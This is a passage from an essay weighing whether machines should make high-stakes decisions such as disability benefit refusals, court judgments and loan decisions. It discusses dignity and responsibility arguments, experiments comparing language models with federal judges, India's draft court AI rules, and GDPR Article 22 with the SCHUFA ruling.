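Huq does find one important difference, which he illustrates with an example adapted from the philosopher Martin Smith. A laptop shows a blue screen nine-tenths of the time. Its owner, who is out, believes the screen is blue now because it usually is. A friend who walks past also believes it is blue, but because she sees it, she would have believed otherwise if it had been another colour. Her evidence, unlike the owner's, is sensitive to the truth in this case. Huq thinks sensitivity matters when the state assigns blame in order to deter people. If the state punishes people on the odds alone, behaving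 well won't protect them, so the threat of punishment does little to deter them. He sees no similar objection to using statistics for prediction, which is governments' main use of machine learning.

The example may help the driver more than Huq allows. She is asking about a present fact, whether her illness qualifies her now. If the system refuses her because nine in ten people with similar records can work, it would refuse her even if she could not. Her complaint has nothing to do with deterrence. She wants a decision that depends on whether she herself can work. Still, better evidence, such as a diary of her symptoms, would provide that without a human decider.

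*The Right to be an Exception to a Data-Driven Rule* (2022) proposes three considerations for such cases: individualization, uncertainty and harm. For the driver, these mean asking how closely the rule fits her circumstances, how uncertain its result is for someone like her, and how much a mistake would harm her. An unusual illness and the possible loss of her income are both reasons to look more closely. A shop that uses a similar rule to choose which coupons to send her can be less careful.

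### Could a machine predict what people would judge right?

Part of the driver's case is an ethical question. Records can show how often she is confined to bed, but not whether it is reasonable to expect someone to hold down a job that she could do three days a week. Huq thinks machine decisions are not yet appropriate when they have an ethical component like this, when there is too little past data, or when nothing measurable corresponds to what the agency wants to know. This is a substantial concession, because it may rule out machine decisions in the hardest benefit cases.

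One way around the problem is to train a system on what people judge to be right. DeVita's *Can Artificial Intelligence Make High-Stakes Decisions?* discusses such a proposal by Walter Sinnott-Armstrong and Joshua Skorburg. Their example is choosing who gets a kidney. Researchers would survey people to find out which features they consider morally relevant, such as a patient's age, health and time on the waiting list. They would remove the influence of features such as race, gender and religion, and combine the results with ethical rules. Some features, such as a history of alcohol abuse, would remain controversial.

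DeVita thinks a machine would still lack the moral knowledge that people gain through relationships and social experience. He considers the objection that this may not matter, because a system trained on enough human judgments might combine the relevant information more accurately than any person could and reliably predict what people would decide. On this view, it is unclear why the system would also need empathy.

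He answers that what people would judge right may not be right, and that someone has to choose whose judgments the system learns from. He adds that people change their choices when they know they are training an AI, and that a list of relevant features doesn't determine how much each one counts. Suppose one patient scores 8 for health and 2 for waiting time, and another scores 4 and 7. If health counts for 60 percent, the first patient wins by 5.6 to 5.2. If the two count equally, the second wins by 5.5 to 5. Surveys can show what weights people prefer, but the people surveyed may disagree, and the majority may be wrong.

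These are good reasons not to treat a prediction as a moral verdict, but they apply to officials too. An official who learned the job from her predecessors may have learned their prejudices, and she also has to weigh competing considerations. The objection that someone must choose the weights is really about who has the authority to choose them.

DeVita also argues that people sometimes rightly break rules or depart from their past behaviour, and that this flexibility would be difficult or impossible to program into an ideally rational machine. This argument is less convincing for language models, which learn from examples that include exceptions and are far from ideally rational. They may still make the wrong exceptions, but the agency can test for that.

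A machine that predicts officials' decisions very accurately could help the driver if officials have usually judged people like her well. But if they used to dismiss illnesses that come and go, it would predict that they would dismiss hers.

### Does a person owe her understanding?

Even a correct, well-reasoned refusal might seem cold if no human being considered what it would do to the driver. The philosopher Christine Susienka thinks it would also be a moral failure. In *Bearing the Moral Weight*, she argues that handing high-stakes decisions to AI risks degrading human dignity, even if the AI always reaches the same conclusions as experts. She focuses on relationships that already carry duties, such as those between doctors and patients, judges and defendants, and fellow citizens.

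Susienka's argument relies on what the philosopher Stephen Darwall called recognition respect, which people are owed simply because they are human moral agents. She holds that a high-stakes decision shows this respect only if someone bears its moral weight. That person must know what the decision will mean for the individual's life and endorse it in her particular case. An official who merely passes on the system's refusal does not bear that weight. To do so, he would have to understand that the driver may lose her home and still be prepared to say that refusing her is right.

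This premise requires capacities on the inner reading. In reply to the objection that AI systems are now agents too, Susienka accepts that many pursue goals and respond to their surroundings, but denies that they can take moral responsibility or recognise another person. She says they lack self-consciousness, emotions and the human vulnerability that can give rise to compassion. She adds that even if an AI could bear the weight of a decision, people might still be wrong to pass it on to something that lacks their obligations to one another. This second argument doesn't depend on missing capacities, since even a compassionate machine would not be the driver's fellow citizen.

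Susienka also thinks that people who hand over such decisions harm themselves. Drawing on John Dewey, she argues that people flourish partly by taking responsibility for their society, and that they may lose the habit if machines make the decisions for them. Having to apply a law to particular people also keeps officials asking whether the law is good. An official who has to turn away one sick person after another may start to doubt the rule and tell her superiors. If a machine applies the rule instead, even correctly, no official has that experience, although the agency could learn something similar from complaints or from statistics on what happens to the people it refuses.

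Huq argues that human decisions can be worse for dignity than machine decisions. Susienka lists him among the advocates of a right to a human decision, but his article argues against one. An official may rush the driver's case or take a dislike to her, and she has to describe her worst days to a powerful stranger. Huq points to users of the therapy chatbot Woebot who found it easier to talk to because they didn't feel judged. Susienka accepts that some people might prefer an AI, for example if officials have a history of treating people like them unfairly, and she doesn't want to stop them from having an AI decide. She also accepts that AI may sometimes be the best option overall. So her argument fits a right to a human decision that the driver could give up.

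Lotteries also challenge this premise. A government that drafts soldiers by lot may send a man to his death without anyone considering his circumstances, yet many people think a lottery is fairer than letting officials choose. Susienka considers a related suggestion, that AI judges would treat people as equals by putting everyone through the same procedure. She replies that equal treatment of this kind still fails to recognise anybody. But the lottery shows that not every grave decision requires someone to understand the person it affects. A defender can restrict the premise to decisions that pass judgment on someone. It would then no longer apply to the draft, which picks men at random, but would still apply to the driver, who was refused for not being ill enough.

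The most difficult question for Susienka is how often officials give people the recognition she describes. If the agency's staff each sign two hundred refusals a day, replacing them with a machine takes very little recognition away from the driver. Susienka could say that the staff are failing in their duty and that the agency should give them more time. That may be right, but her argument is then for better human decisions, and keeping the present staff would not be enough.

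### Who answers for the refusal?

Someone who loses her income because of a mistake wants to know who is responsible. A responsibility gap exists when a system causes harm and it would be unfair to hold anyone responsible. Susienka traces the term to a 2004 article by Matthias on learning machines.

In the driver's case, there could be a gap in responsibility. The doctor's note was true. The company that built the system wrote no rule about multiple sclerosis, because the system learned its patterns from past cases. The agency's managers bought a product that had passed its tests, and no official decided to refuse her. The doctor, the company and the managers can each blame someone else, and the system cannot sincerely apologise to her or compensate her.

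Because the machine lacks these capacities, it can't answer for its decisions, but the agency that uses it can. The agency can accept responsibility in advance for every refusal its system issues, much as an employer answers for what its employees do at work. It would then have to explain the refusal to the driver, correct it and pay what it owes her, whether or not any individual was at fault. Large organisations already need such rules, because their mistakes often result from small contributions by many people.

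This doesn't satisfy someone who thinks serious harm always calls for a person to blame, but sometimes nobody deserves blame. If everyone involved took reasonable care and the system still made an unforeseeable error, punishing an official would be unfair. If someone did not take care, that person is at fault and there is no gap in responsibility.

Susienka thinks someone must take responsibility for correct decisions too, whereas a responsibility gap in the usual sense arises only after something goes wrong. Making the agency liable would not meet her requirement.

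Pope Leo XIV's encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas* (2026) is about "safeguarding the human person in the time of artificial intelligence". Paragraphs 99 and 102 to 105 make claims about both what machines lack and accountability.

Someone can accept the claim about accountability without accepting the claim about machines. If engineers built a machine that was wise and cared about the people it dealt with, the claim about what machines lack would be false. The agency would still owe the driver an explanation, because it used public power to refuse her. It already owes her one today if a wise official makes the mistake.

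Whether machines lack these capacities affects how much responsibility remains with people. If a machine could answer for its decisions, the agency might try to shift some of the blame onto it, as it might with an employee who ignored his training. The agency has no such excuse if machines can't answer for anything. The claim that machines lack these capacities therefore supports the claim that people remain responsible, although people could remain responsible even if machines had them.

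Accountability also leads to a different practical conclusion. If it is wrong to let a machine without wisdom decide, and the agency's system has none, then the agency must not let it decide. Accountability allows the agency to use the system for decisions as long as somebody can explain and correct its refusals. If nobody at the agency can find out why the system refused the driver, the agency fails that condition, however wise the system is.

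### Who has the authority?

Wisdom alone doesn't give someone the authority to decide. The driver's neighbour may be a retired neurologist who understands her illness far better than the agency does, but if he decides that she qualifies, she still doesn't get the benefit, because he has no authority to grant it.

A mind doesn't seem necessary either. Companies can hire and dismiss people, reject insurance claims and, under contract, run services for governments. A company may count as an agent because it pursues goals, but it doesn't feel concern for anyone. The people it acts through can, so the example doesn't prove that a machine could hold authority with no people behind it. In the driver's case, though, the agency holds the authority and uses the system to exercise it.

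A refused applicant can ask whether the law lets the agency use a machine to refuse her. If the law requires an official to be satisfied that an applicant can work, a refusal made without an official is invalid even if it is correct. If the legislature changes the law to allow automated refusals, that objection no longer applies. The same is true of lotteries, which are equally mindless whether or not the law authorizes them. A government can draft soldiers by lot under a law that provides for it, but an official who privately drew lots to decide disability claims would be abusing her position.

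Some people think a legislature may never hand certain decisions to a machine. They can't defend this by arguing that the machine lacks legal authority, because a legislature can grant it. They need another premise, such as that the driver is entitled to be understood by a person.

Automation can also increase an authority's power in practice. Huq observes that relying only on machines makes it cheaper for the state to use its powers. An agency that needs an official for every review may check the driver's benefit every few years, but with a nearly free system it could check every week. The law might permit both, and the weekly checks could make her life much worse even if each was accurate. Huq shares the concern about concentrated power but doubts that an individual right to a human decision would do much to reduce it. A legal limit on how often the agency may review her would address the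 problem more directly.

### Does public opinion settle the matter?

Many people prefer human decision-makers to algorithms without knowing which performs better, a tendency known as algorithm aversion. They may want to keep control, feel that it is wrong for a program to judge them, or believe that experts know things no program could. They may also be quicker to forgive a person's mistake than a machine's.

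Only some of these are good reasons for denying the agency's system the right to decide. The wish for another person's understanding reflects a serious linking premise, but ignorance of how well a system performs doesn't. According to Huq, Flint, Michigan, had a highly effective machine-learning tool for finding defective water pipes. In 2018 the city gave in to pressure from residents and returned to human decisions, and it then found defective pipes at a far lower rate. The residents' objections may have been sincere, but the people whose defective pipes the city missed had good reason to want the tool back.

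Opinion also varies with the question. Huq cites a 2018 survey in which most patients preferred seeing a doctor in person to virtual care. Susienka cites a 2021 poll in which more than half of Europeans supported replacing some of their legislators with AI. Susienka treats the poll as a reason to ask why people have lost so much trust in one another, rather than as evidence that automating parliaments would be legitimate. Huq also suggests that what seems dehumanising today may seem sensible to the next generation.

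An agency should still pay attention to what people think. Some research suggests people are more willing to obey officials who seem to have treated them fairly, although Huq notes that other researchers have challenged this finding. Citizens also have a right to decide through their elected representatives what the agency may automate, and Susienka wants public deliberation to settle where a right to a human decision should apply. A resulting law gives the agency legal authority, which an opinion poll cannot. But voters can also authorise an unfair procedure. If they approved a cheap system that ignored bad days, the driver could accept that the agency was acting lawfully and still object that it had never considered whether she could work.

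## Should a machine judge court cases?

Weizenbaum thought people should never hand judges' decisions to computers. The law professor Eric Posner and Shivam Saran, both at the University of Chicago, have since given language models cases that real judges had decided in earlier experiments. The best models followed the law more closely than the judges did, but that doesn't settle which judged better.

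### A war-crimes appeal

Posner and Saran (2025), in *Judge AI*, repeated an experiment that other researchers had carried out with 31 US federal judges. Participants must uphold or overturn a lower court's decision in a simulated appeal at the international tribunal for war crimes in the former Yugoslavia. The researchers used four versions of the appeal, varying whether the case papers portray the defendant sympathetically and whether the lower court followed precedent (earlier rulings on the same question).

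The model, GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, received the facts, the legal arguments, the relevant law, a summary of the precedents and the lower court's judgment. Precedent strongly affected its decisions and sympathy did not. Students had shown a similar pattern in the same experiment, but the judges had shown the opposite one, with sympathy influencing their decisions. Posner and Saran then tried various prompts to make GPT-4o decide more like a judge, without success.

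However, only 31 judges took part in the experiment, an average of fewer than eight for each of its four versions, so the result needs support from other studies.

### An accident in another state

A second paper, *Silicon Formalism*, covers a more ordinary case, in which one person sues another over a car accident outside their home state and the court must choose which state's law to apply. Daniel Klerman and Holger Spamann had given this case to 61 US federal judges, and Posner and Saran gave it to GPT-5 and other models.

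Which state's law applies depends on where the court is. Wyoming has a firm rule to apply the law of the place where the accident happened. South Dakota has a looser standard, applying the law of the state with the most significant relationship to the case, which Klerman and Spamann assumed to be the state where both people live. They also varied whether the accident happened in Kansas or Nebraska and which person seemed more sympathetic, making eight versions of the case.

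Computertrends' *AI jako soudce* lists how often each decider chose the legally correct answer:

| Decider | Followed the law |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 100% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92% |
| o4-mini | 79% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 75% |
| Federal judges | 52% |
| GPT-4.1 | 50% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 50% |

Sympathy had no significant effect on GPT-5 or, this time, on the judges. So the evidence that judges favour sympathetic parties comes only from the war-crimes case.

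A score near 50 percent can come from guessing or from consistently applying the same law. A judge who always applied the law of the place of the accident would be right every time in Wyoming and wrong every time in South Dakota. According to *OpenAI GPT-5 surpasse les juges fédéraux dans une expérience de raisonnement juridique*, Klerman and Spamann acknowledge a related flaw in their design. Wyoming's rule always leads to the law of the place of the accident, and South Dakota's standard always leads to the law of the shared home. If judges follow the law more often in Wyoming, they may respect firm rules more than standards, or they may prefer the law that Wyoming's rule selects.

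It is also harder to say which answer is correct under South Dakota law, because its standard leaves judges some discretion. A judge who thought that the state where the accident happened had the closest relationship to the case was not plainly breaking the law. Wyoming's rule leaves judges much less discretion, and they made mistakes there too.

### Poor judgment or equal treatment?

Suppose two men committed the same acts in the same war, and the precedents support their appeals equally. One has a devoted family and writes moving letters, and the other is sullen. If the first wins and the second loses, the second has been treated unfairly, and a decider that ignored the letters would have protected him. On this reading, GPT-4o treated people equally, unlike the judges.

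Posner and Saran lean towards seeing the judges' apparent weakness as a strength, because a judge can depart from a strict rule that would lead to a bad result. A formalist, in their terms, decides by the legal rules alone, while a realist also considers matters such as fairness. In an April 2026 lecture reported by UChicago News, Posner pointed out that law students tend to be rigid formalists too, and asked, "Would you want law students to be judges?"

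Most people would not want law students to judge cases, but their reasons need not include that students follow precedent too faithfully. Students haven't finished learning the law, have seen few witnesses lie, and have never run a trial. Medical students may also follow a checklist more closely than experienced surgeons do, but we would need to know what happened to the patients to judge whether the surgeons were right to skip a step. The comparison with students shows that GPT-4o lacked the judges' habit of departing from the law. To show that the habit is a good one, Posner would need evidence that it led to better decisions.

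The experiments were not designed to test whether a judge is wise. A better test would use pairs of cases. Suppose tenants have 14 days to appeal against an eviction unless they have a good reason for delay. Two tenants miss the deadline, one because he was in a coma and the other, who is much more likeable, because he forgot. A judge with good judgment would excuse only the first, a merely soft-hearted judge might excuse both, and a rigid one would excuse neither. Versions of the war-crimes appeal differed in how likeable the defendant seemed and whether the lower court had followed precedent, but not in whether there was a good reason to depart from the law, so the appeal can be used to detect soft-heartedness but not wisdom.

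A model that ignores sympathy may still be swayed by other irrelevant things. Other models have changed their moral judgments when researchers only relabelled the options, and a skilful lawyer may persuade a model that a sad story does not. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026) examines how easily arguments sway models used as legal decision tools. Equal treatment is also little comfort if the law is bad. Mystal (2026), in *What Happens When ‘Your Honor’ Is a Robot?*, argues that AI will reproduce the racism already present in American justice. Posner and Saran's experiments did not vary race, so they do not test his claim. A court, like a bank, could look for such bias by altering details in its files and checking whether the model's decisions change.

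Posner offers another explanation for the models' formalism, which he calls the "paradox of the official story". Models learn law largely from published opinions and textbooks, in which judges follow the law. But judges don't always publish their real reasons, so a model may reproduce how they justify decisions rather than how they make them.

A model that learned only from the reasons judges state might not pick up the ones they leave out, which may make it preferable to a judge. Someone who loses a case can appeal against the reasons in the judgment, but not against a reason the judge kept to herself. If she found the other side more likeable but wrote that precedent left her no choice, the loser would be arguing about precedent instead of her real reason. But some unstated reasons are good ones, such as a sense that the people who wrote the rule never imagined a case like this. The model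 might miss those as well.

### Doubt and the burden of punishing

Two defenders of human judgment raise objections that would still apply if machines performed better. Chakravarti, who studies juries at Wesleyan University, starts with the 2026 film *Mercy*, in which an AI judge tries a police officer for murdering his wife. The judge gives him a guilt score of 97.5 percent, and he will be executed unless he can lower it to 92 percent.

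Even if such scores were perfectly accurate, 80 in every 1,000 people with a score of 92 would be innocent. The score at least makes this risk explicit, whereas jurors in an ordinary trial are told only that they must find guilt "beyond a reasonable doubt" and must work out together what that requires. But Chakravarti thinks a number leaves out what matters about doubt. In her view, an AI tool measures the quantity of uncertainty, while jurors must also consider its quality.

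Two jurors might both be 90 percent sure that the officer is guilty. One is troubled because two witnesses disagree about the time. An hour's discussion might resolve that, so the jury should keep talking. The other is troubled because the police never looked for another suspect. Discussion can't make up for the missing investigation, so this doubt may be a reason to acquit.

Telling these doubts apart is a form of metacognition. Models have been weak at it, but it belongs to the functional reading, so a later model could be good at it. Chakravarti also holds that jurors must feel the gravity of perhaps hurting an innocent person, and she cites Cantwell Smith's view that judgment takes more than calculation. This requirement belongs to the inner reading of what a decider needs, and it is harder for any machine to meet.

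She supports the claim with the history of reasonable doubt. According to the legal scholar James Whitman, medieval Christian jurors were afraid to judge and punish, which they thought was God's work. The phrase "beyond a reasonable doubt" later reflected that hesitation, and the requirement that all twelve jurors agree gave them "moral comfort" by dividing responsibility among them.

That history also suggests a difficulty, because a rule that comforts jurors makes it easier for them to convict. Courts have therefore not always wanted jurors to feel the full weight of punishment. Chakravarti could answer that twelve jurors who share the burden of punishing someone still feel it, while nobody would have to if a machine gave the verdict. This is a good reason to keep people in charge of criminal punishment, if somebody ought to feel that burden at all. It matters much less in a dispute between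 two insurance companies over a damaged roof, where nobody is being punished.

Lord Sumption, a retired justice of the UK Supreme Court, values AI for managing large volumes of material, especially in complex fraud cases, according to Scottish Legal News' *Lord Sumption warns AI should never replace human judges*. But he thinks it lacks "an ability to empathise with human beings", and that a judge's impressions and moral and emotional responses matter in all judging, along with her logic.

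The war-crimes experiment poses a problem for this view. Empathy helps a judge understand why a frightened woman stayed with a violent husband, but it may also lead the judge to favour the defendant with the moving letters. Judges can't easily use empathy to understand people without also letting it bias them. Sumption needs to show that training and the duty to give reasons limit this bias, and the results from those 31 judges suggest that they don't always do so.

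His other argument is about public confidence. He predicts that people will accept losing a case less readily when a machine decides it than when a human does. This could be true however well the machine decides, and a court can't do its job if people refuse to accept its judgments. But another senior judge expects the opposite.

### The case for a machine judge

Sir Geoffrey Vos, the Master of the Rolls and one of the most senior judges in England and Wales, thinks litigants will come to trust machine decisions once they prove at least as reliable as human ones. According to Legal Cheek's *Public likely to accept AI-made decisions in time, says top judge* (2026), he suggested starting with cases where an algorithm can largely determine the result, such as personal injury compensation or the value of shares in minority shareholder disputes. He also expects people to accept machine decisions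 in small disputes because of the cost.

Vos pointed to eBay, which he said resolves 60 million disputes a year, 90 percent of them without human intervention. That shows people will use such a system when they have little to lose, such as the price of headphones that never arrived, but not whether a father would accept a machine's decision that he may not see his children.

Vos would let a machine decide a case alone only if the parties gave "freely and fully informed consent". He called the right to a human judicial decision "deeply entrenched". He also warned that a judge with 1,000 recommendations to review would come under pressure to approve them, so keeping a judge's name on the decision might not preserve that right.

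The lawyer Zoe McCallum went further in November 2026, in a speech for a debate at a media law conference. Inforrm published it as *I would rather be judged by a robot* (2026), with a joking credit to Claude and a warning that neither author necessarily holds the views in it. The speech is advocacy, but several of its arguments deserve an answer.

Speed is the most straightforward argument for machine judges. The backlog in the Crown Court, which tries serious crimes in England and Wales, reached 80,000 cases at the end of 2025, and some people wait three to five years for a trial. A fair comparison would therefore set a machine against a four-year wait for a judgment, during which witnesses forget what they saw, as well as against a careful human judge. However, a faster judge would shorten only part of the process, because a criminal trial also needs lawyers, witnesses and a jury, unless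 the machine replaces the jury too.

Posner's results give some support to McCallum's argument from consistency. She also cites a famous study of parole decisions in which judges were more generous after lunch, but according to one reply in her footnotes the study overlooked other factors, and according to another it overestimated the effect. The judges in the car-accident experiment disagreed about the same question, so the case for consistent decisions doesn't depend on the parole study.

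On bias, she notes that 1.6 percent of judges are Black, compared with 1.4 percent ten years ago, and that 70 percent used to be barristers. She says an AI can learn from every perspective "we choose to give it". But if a company chooses those perspectives, it gains more influence over the courts than any group of barristers has. Mystal objects that these AIs are closed commercial products, which their owners can adjust in secret and which nobody can examine on appeal. A court could partly meet this objection by fixing the version it uses and letting both sides test it.

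Her argument about witnesses is the weakest. She compares judging honesty from a face to reading tea leaves, but then argues in AI's favour that it is getting better at recognising faces and emotions. If a nervous face is poor evidence of lying, even a machine that detects nervousness perfectly will be little better at spotting lies. It would do better to compare the witness's account with phone records.

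McCallum also claims that judges often construct their reasons after deciding, and that research into the internals of AI systems could make a machine's reasons more transparent than a person's, though she concedes that this research is contested. Posner thinks a machine's reasons are currently less transparent, because models write plausible arguments that may have nothing to do with what produced the decision. Both can be right. Neither a judge's explanation nor a model's reliably shows how the decision was reached, but a court can run a model again with one fact changed, which it can't do with a judge who remembers the case.

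That advantage doesn't determine who should answer for the result. Posner said that if a case is so close that a coin toss might as well decide it, he wants a person to toss the coin, "so we can argue about it". A person's coin toss gives no better a decision than a machine's, so his reason must be that the losing side would have someone to object to.

### Private arbitration and the Indian draft

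Posner thinks AI could become established in arbitration before it does in the courts. In arbitration, the parties agree to let a private decision-maker settle their dispute instead of a court. UChicago News reports that the American Arbitration Association, which administers such cases, has developed an AI-driven platform. Platforms of this kind could make decisions much faster and cheaper.

Arbitration fits Vos's condition better than a court does, because it depends on agreement. Two construction firms that disagree about an invoice can compare the cost of a human arbitrator with the cost of a machine and choose. But many people agree to arbitration by accepting a long contract they haven't read. A customer who clicked "I accept" to open a phone account has consented in a sense, but her consent is hardly "fully informed". Her agreement should count only if the company offered her a real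 choice of a human arbitrator when the dispute arose.

India's Supreme Court has proposed a much firmer limit for its courts, despite their backlog of more than 56 million cases. Its Artificial Intelligence Committee published draft regulations, dated 3 June 2026, for consultation. According to *Fifty-Seven Million Cases* (rawveg, 2026), the draft would keep AI "strictly subservient to human judgment and judicial authority". The regulations do not yet bind the courts.

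The draft would permit AI for scheduling, transcription, translation, legal research and checking documents. It would forbid AI to decide cases, pass sentence or produce risk scores of any kind, including predictions of whether a defendant will reoffend, assessments for bail, and ratings of a witness's credibility. No authority could relax these bans.

So the draft rules out some machine advice as well as machine decisions. A judge who consulted a reoffending score would break the rules even if she then ignored it. This makes sense as a precaution against a number influencing a judge more than it should, since it doesn't rely on her to resist. But it also means that a judge who overestimates how dangerous poor defendants are could not use an accurate score to correct her mistake.

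The permitted uses can also cause harm. If a translation tool renders "I pushed him away" as "I pushed him over", it has changed the evidence in an assault case without deciding anything. A research tool that misses the one favourable precedent can also affect the outcome. It is easy to write a rule that separates assisting from deciding, but a court also needs to check the assistance wherever a mistake could change the outcome.

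### What different kinds of judging require

The Indian draft bans machine decisions for a small debt and a murder alike. Vos distinguishes cases by the kind of question they raise and whether the parties consent. What judges do in a case helps to show where a machine's missing capacities matter.

| Work | Example | What it calls for |
|---|---|---|
| Calculating a sum | Lost wages after an injury | Accuracy, once somebody has settled the inputs |
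| Finding facts | Whether a witness is telling the truth | Theory of mind and curiosity |
| Sentencing | How long a burglar with a sick child should spend in prison | Wisdom, and concern if somebody must bear the burden of punishing |
| Developing the law | Whether an old rule covers a new kind of contract | Wisdom about the law's aims, and authority to change it |

**Calculating a sum** seems to need no mind once the facts are settled. If an injured electrician would have earned $40,000 a year for another 12 years, her lost wages are $480,000 before adjustments. If she says she was about to become a manager earning $60,000 a year, and the court believes her, the loss is $720,000. The multiplication is trivial, but the court must first decide whether she would have been promoted. Vos's proposal is therefore safest where the parties agree on the facts and dispute only the amount.

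**Finding facts** requires theory of mind when a witness's hesitation could mean dishonesty or embarrassment. It also requires some curiosity, though less than a benefits official needs, because in many courts each side has lawyers who look for evidence. But someone without a lawyer may not realise that an old email would win her case, and she could lose if the judge never asks about it.

A machine can read legal documents accurately and still reason badly about the law. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) tested GPT-4.1, Claude 4 Sonnet and a smaller model called Bielik on the qualifying exam for the Polish chamber that hears public procurement appeals. GPT-4.1 extracted formal details such as dates and parties with more than 97 percent accuracy, but the models' legal reasoning was right less than 40 percent of the time. Their drafts sometimes looked professional enough to convince a non-expert,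 which makes the errors harder for litigants to catch.

Those models are now old. GPT-4.1 also scored 50 percent on the car-accident case, which GPT-5 answered perfectly, so we can infer little from the Polish exam about what the best models of late 2026 can do. The exam does show why a court should test legal reasoning separately from reading and have experts mark the answers.

**Sentencing** is harder to score because nobody knows the correct sentence. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026) used the average of the judges' sentences as a benchmark. Every model came closer to that average than the judges did. According to the paper, this suggests that well-prompted models can sentence more accurately, since they would be "closer to any plausible ground truth".

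A model can be closer to the judges' average sentence than the judges typically are, but further from the right sentence. Suppose three judges would give a burglar two, four and nine years. The average is five, and the judges miss it by 3, 1 and 4 years, or about 2.7 on average. A model that gives six years misses it by only one. But if the right sentence is three years, the model is wrong by three years, while the judges are wrong by 1, 1 and 6, which again averages about 2.7.

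The result is still useful evidence of consistency, and a burglar can fairly complain if his sentence depends on which judge he gets. A court could show judges the usual range for similar cases without letting a model choose the sentence. Chakravarti asks whether a person must also bear the weight of sending the burglar to prison, and how much sentences vary doesn't affect that question.

Following the law perfectly helps least with **developing the law**, when a judge has to decide what a rule means in a case that no earlier court considered. In one of Posner's examples, a US appeal judge asked an AI model whether installing an in-ground trampoline counted as "landscaping" under an insurance policy. He found the answer helpful, although the question turned out not to determine the result. Some judges and scholars hope that models can supply objective evidence of what words ordinarily mean,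 but Pruss and Allen criticise this as a false promise in *Against AI Jurisprudence*.

Even complete knowledge of how people use "landscaping" would not settle whether the insurance should cover the trampoline. Other questions are more openly about values. Suppose a builder abandons a kitchen for a better-paid job and compensates the customer in full. On one view, every contract gives him the option to perform or pay, and he has used it. On another, he has broken a promise, and the money doesn't make that right. After studying how models handle such disputes, Rizner concludes in *The AI’s Philosophy of Contract* that choosing a model is itself "an exercise of legal judgment". Rizner works for a company that sells legal AI, but the conclusion doesn't favour any particular product.

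A court that adopted one model would adopt its leanings in every contract case at once. Human judges disagree, which is unfair to some litigants, but higher courts can use those disagreements to see where the law is unclear and to compare the arguments. If every court ran the same model, the disagreements would disappear even when the model was wrong. A company that updated its model could also change the results of thousands of cases without anyone having decided that the law should change, whereas a legislature or an appeal court can change the law openly and explain why.

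## Which decisions does the law reserve for people, and why?

India's draft rules for its courts are unusually strict, but lawmakers elsewhere have also reserved some decisions for people. The European Union restricts automated decisions about loans and jobs, and California will soon stop employers from firing people based solely on a computer's output. Diplomats have argued since 2014 about weapons that select their own targets. A rule adopted so that people can challenge a refusal would still be justified if machines gained wisdom or intentions, unlike a rule adopted only because machines lack them.

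### Loans and other automated decisions in the EU

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing". The right covers decisions that have legal effects for a person or affect them in a similarly significant way. The regulation's preamble gives as examples the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruitment without human intervention.

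Lawyers long disagreed about whether Article 22 of the GDPR was a ban or a right that people had to invoke. *Article 22 GDPR on Automated Individual Decision-Making* (Thouvenin, Früh and Henseler, 2022) examines the dispute. If the baker who wants a loan has to invoke the right, her bank can automate its refusals until somebody objects. If the article is a ban, the bank may be breaking the law even if she never learns that no loan officer reviewed her application.

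The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) first interpreted the article in December 2023, as Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023) explains. A lender had refused a loan to a woman known as OQ after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, supplied negative information about her. When she asked SCHUFA for her data, it told her the score and outlined the method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also said that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

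In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the CJEU held that calculating the score can itself be a decision. According to the German court that referred the case, banks refused a loan in almost all cases where a consumer's score was too low. The score therefore played "a determining role", and Article 22 covered its calculation. Counting only the bank's refusal as a decision would have left a gap in the law, because SCHUFA would not have had to explain the score and the bank, which hadn't calculated it, could not have done so.

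The CJEU's test depends on how decisions are made in practice, whatever the formal arrangement. Suppose 1,000 applicants score below a bank's threshold. If the bank refuses 980 of them, the score in effect determines the outcome, regardless of who signs the letters. If officers look at the applicants' accounts and lend to 400, the score is one piece of evidence among several. The court set no percentage, so it is unclear how the ruling applies to many arrangements between these two.

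The CJEU also settled the older dispute by calling the article "a prohibition in principle", which applies even if nobody invokes it. A bank may automate a decision only if doing so is necessary for a contract with the person, EU or national law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. Even then, the person must be able to give their point of view, contest the result and have a human intervene. The CJEU left the German court to decide whether German law authorised SCHUFA's scores. That court had serious doubts, because the German provision covered the use of scores but not their calculation.

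The judges said the article was needed because automated processing poses risks to people's rights, including errors and discrimination. These are concerns about results, and better software could reduce them. The exceptions also fit badly with the view that only something with a mind may decide, since the baker's consent lets the software decide without making it any wiser. They make more sense if the article is a protection that she can give up or that a legislature can replace with other safeguards. The right to a human who will listen comes closest to the argument that machines lack the capacities needed to decide, but the article would require that human even if a machine could understand her objection perfectly.

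### Attempts to loosen the ban

The European Commission wants to amend Article 22 as part of its Digital Omnibus package. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that the proposal moves the article away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of the Austrian Chamber of Labour, warned that the Commission wanted to abandon the general ban and make automated decisions easier.

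Member states resisted, and by March 2026 a draft compromise appeared to have dropped the change to the article's structure, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). The Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), an explanatory note from April, describes a text that keeps the prohibition but clarifies the exception for contracts. Under this text, an automated decision could count as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it. This concession matters because an officer can nearly always assess a loan, so a strict reading of "necessary" would leave banks little use for the exception.

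The Council agreed its position on the whole package on 21 October 2026, and negotiations can begin once the European Parliament adopts its own, according to Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin's *Two-Minute Recap Data Protection Law Matters Around The Globe* (2026). The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* does not include Article 22 in its list of the main changes in that position. The existing article stays in force for now.

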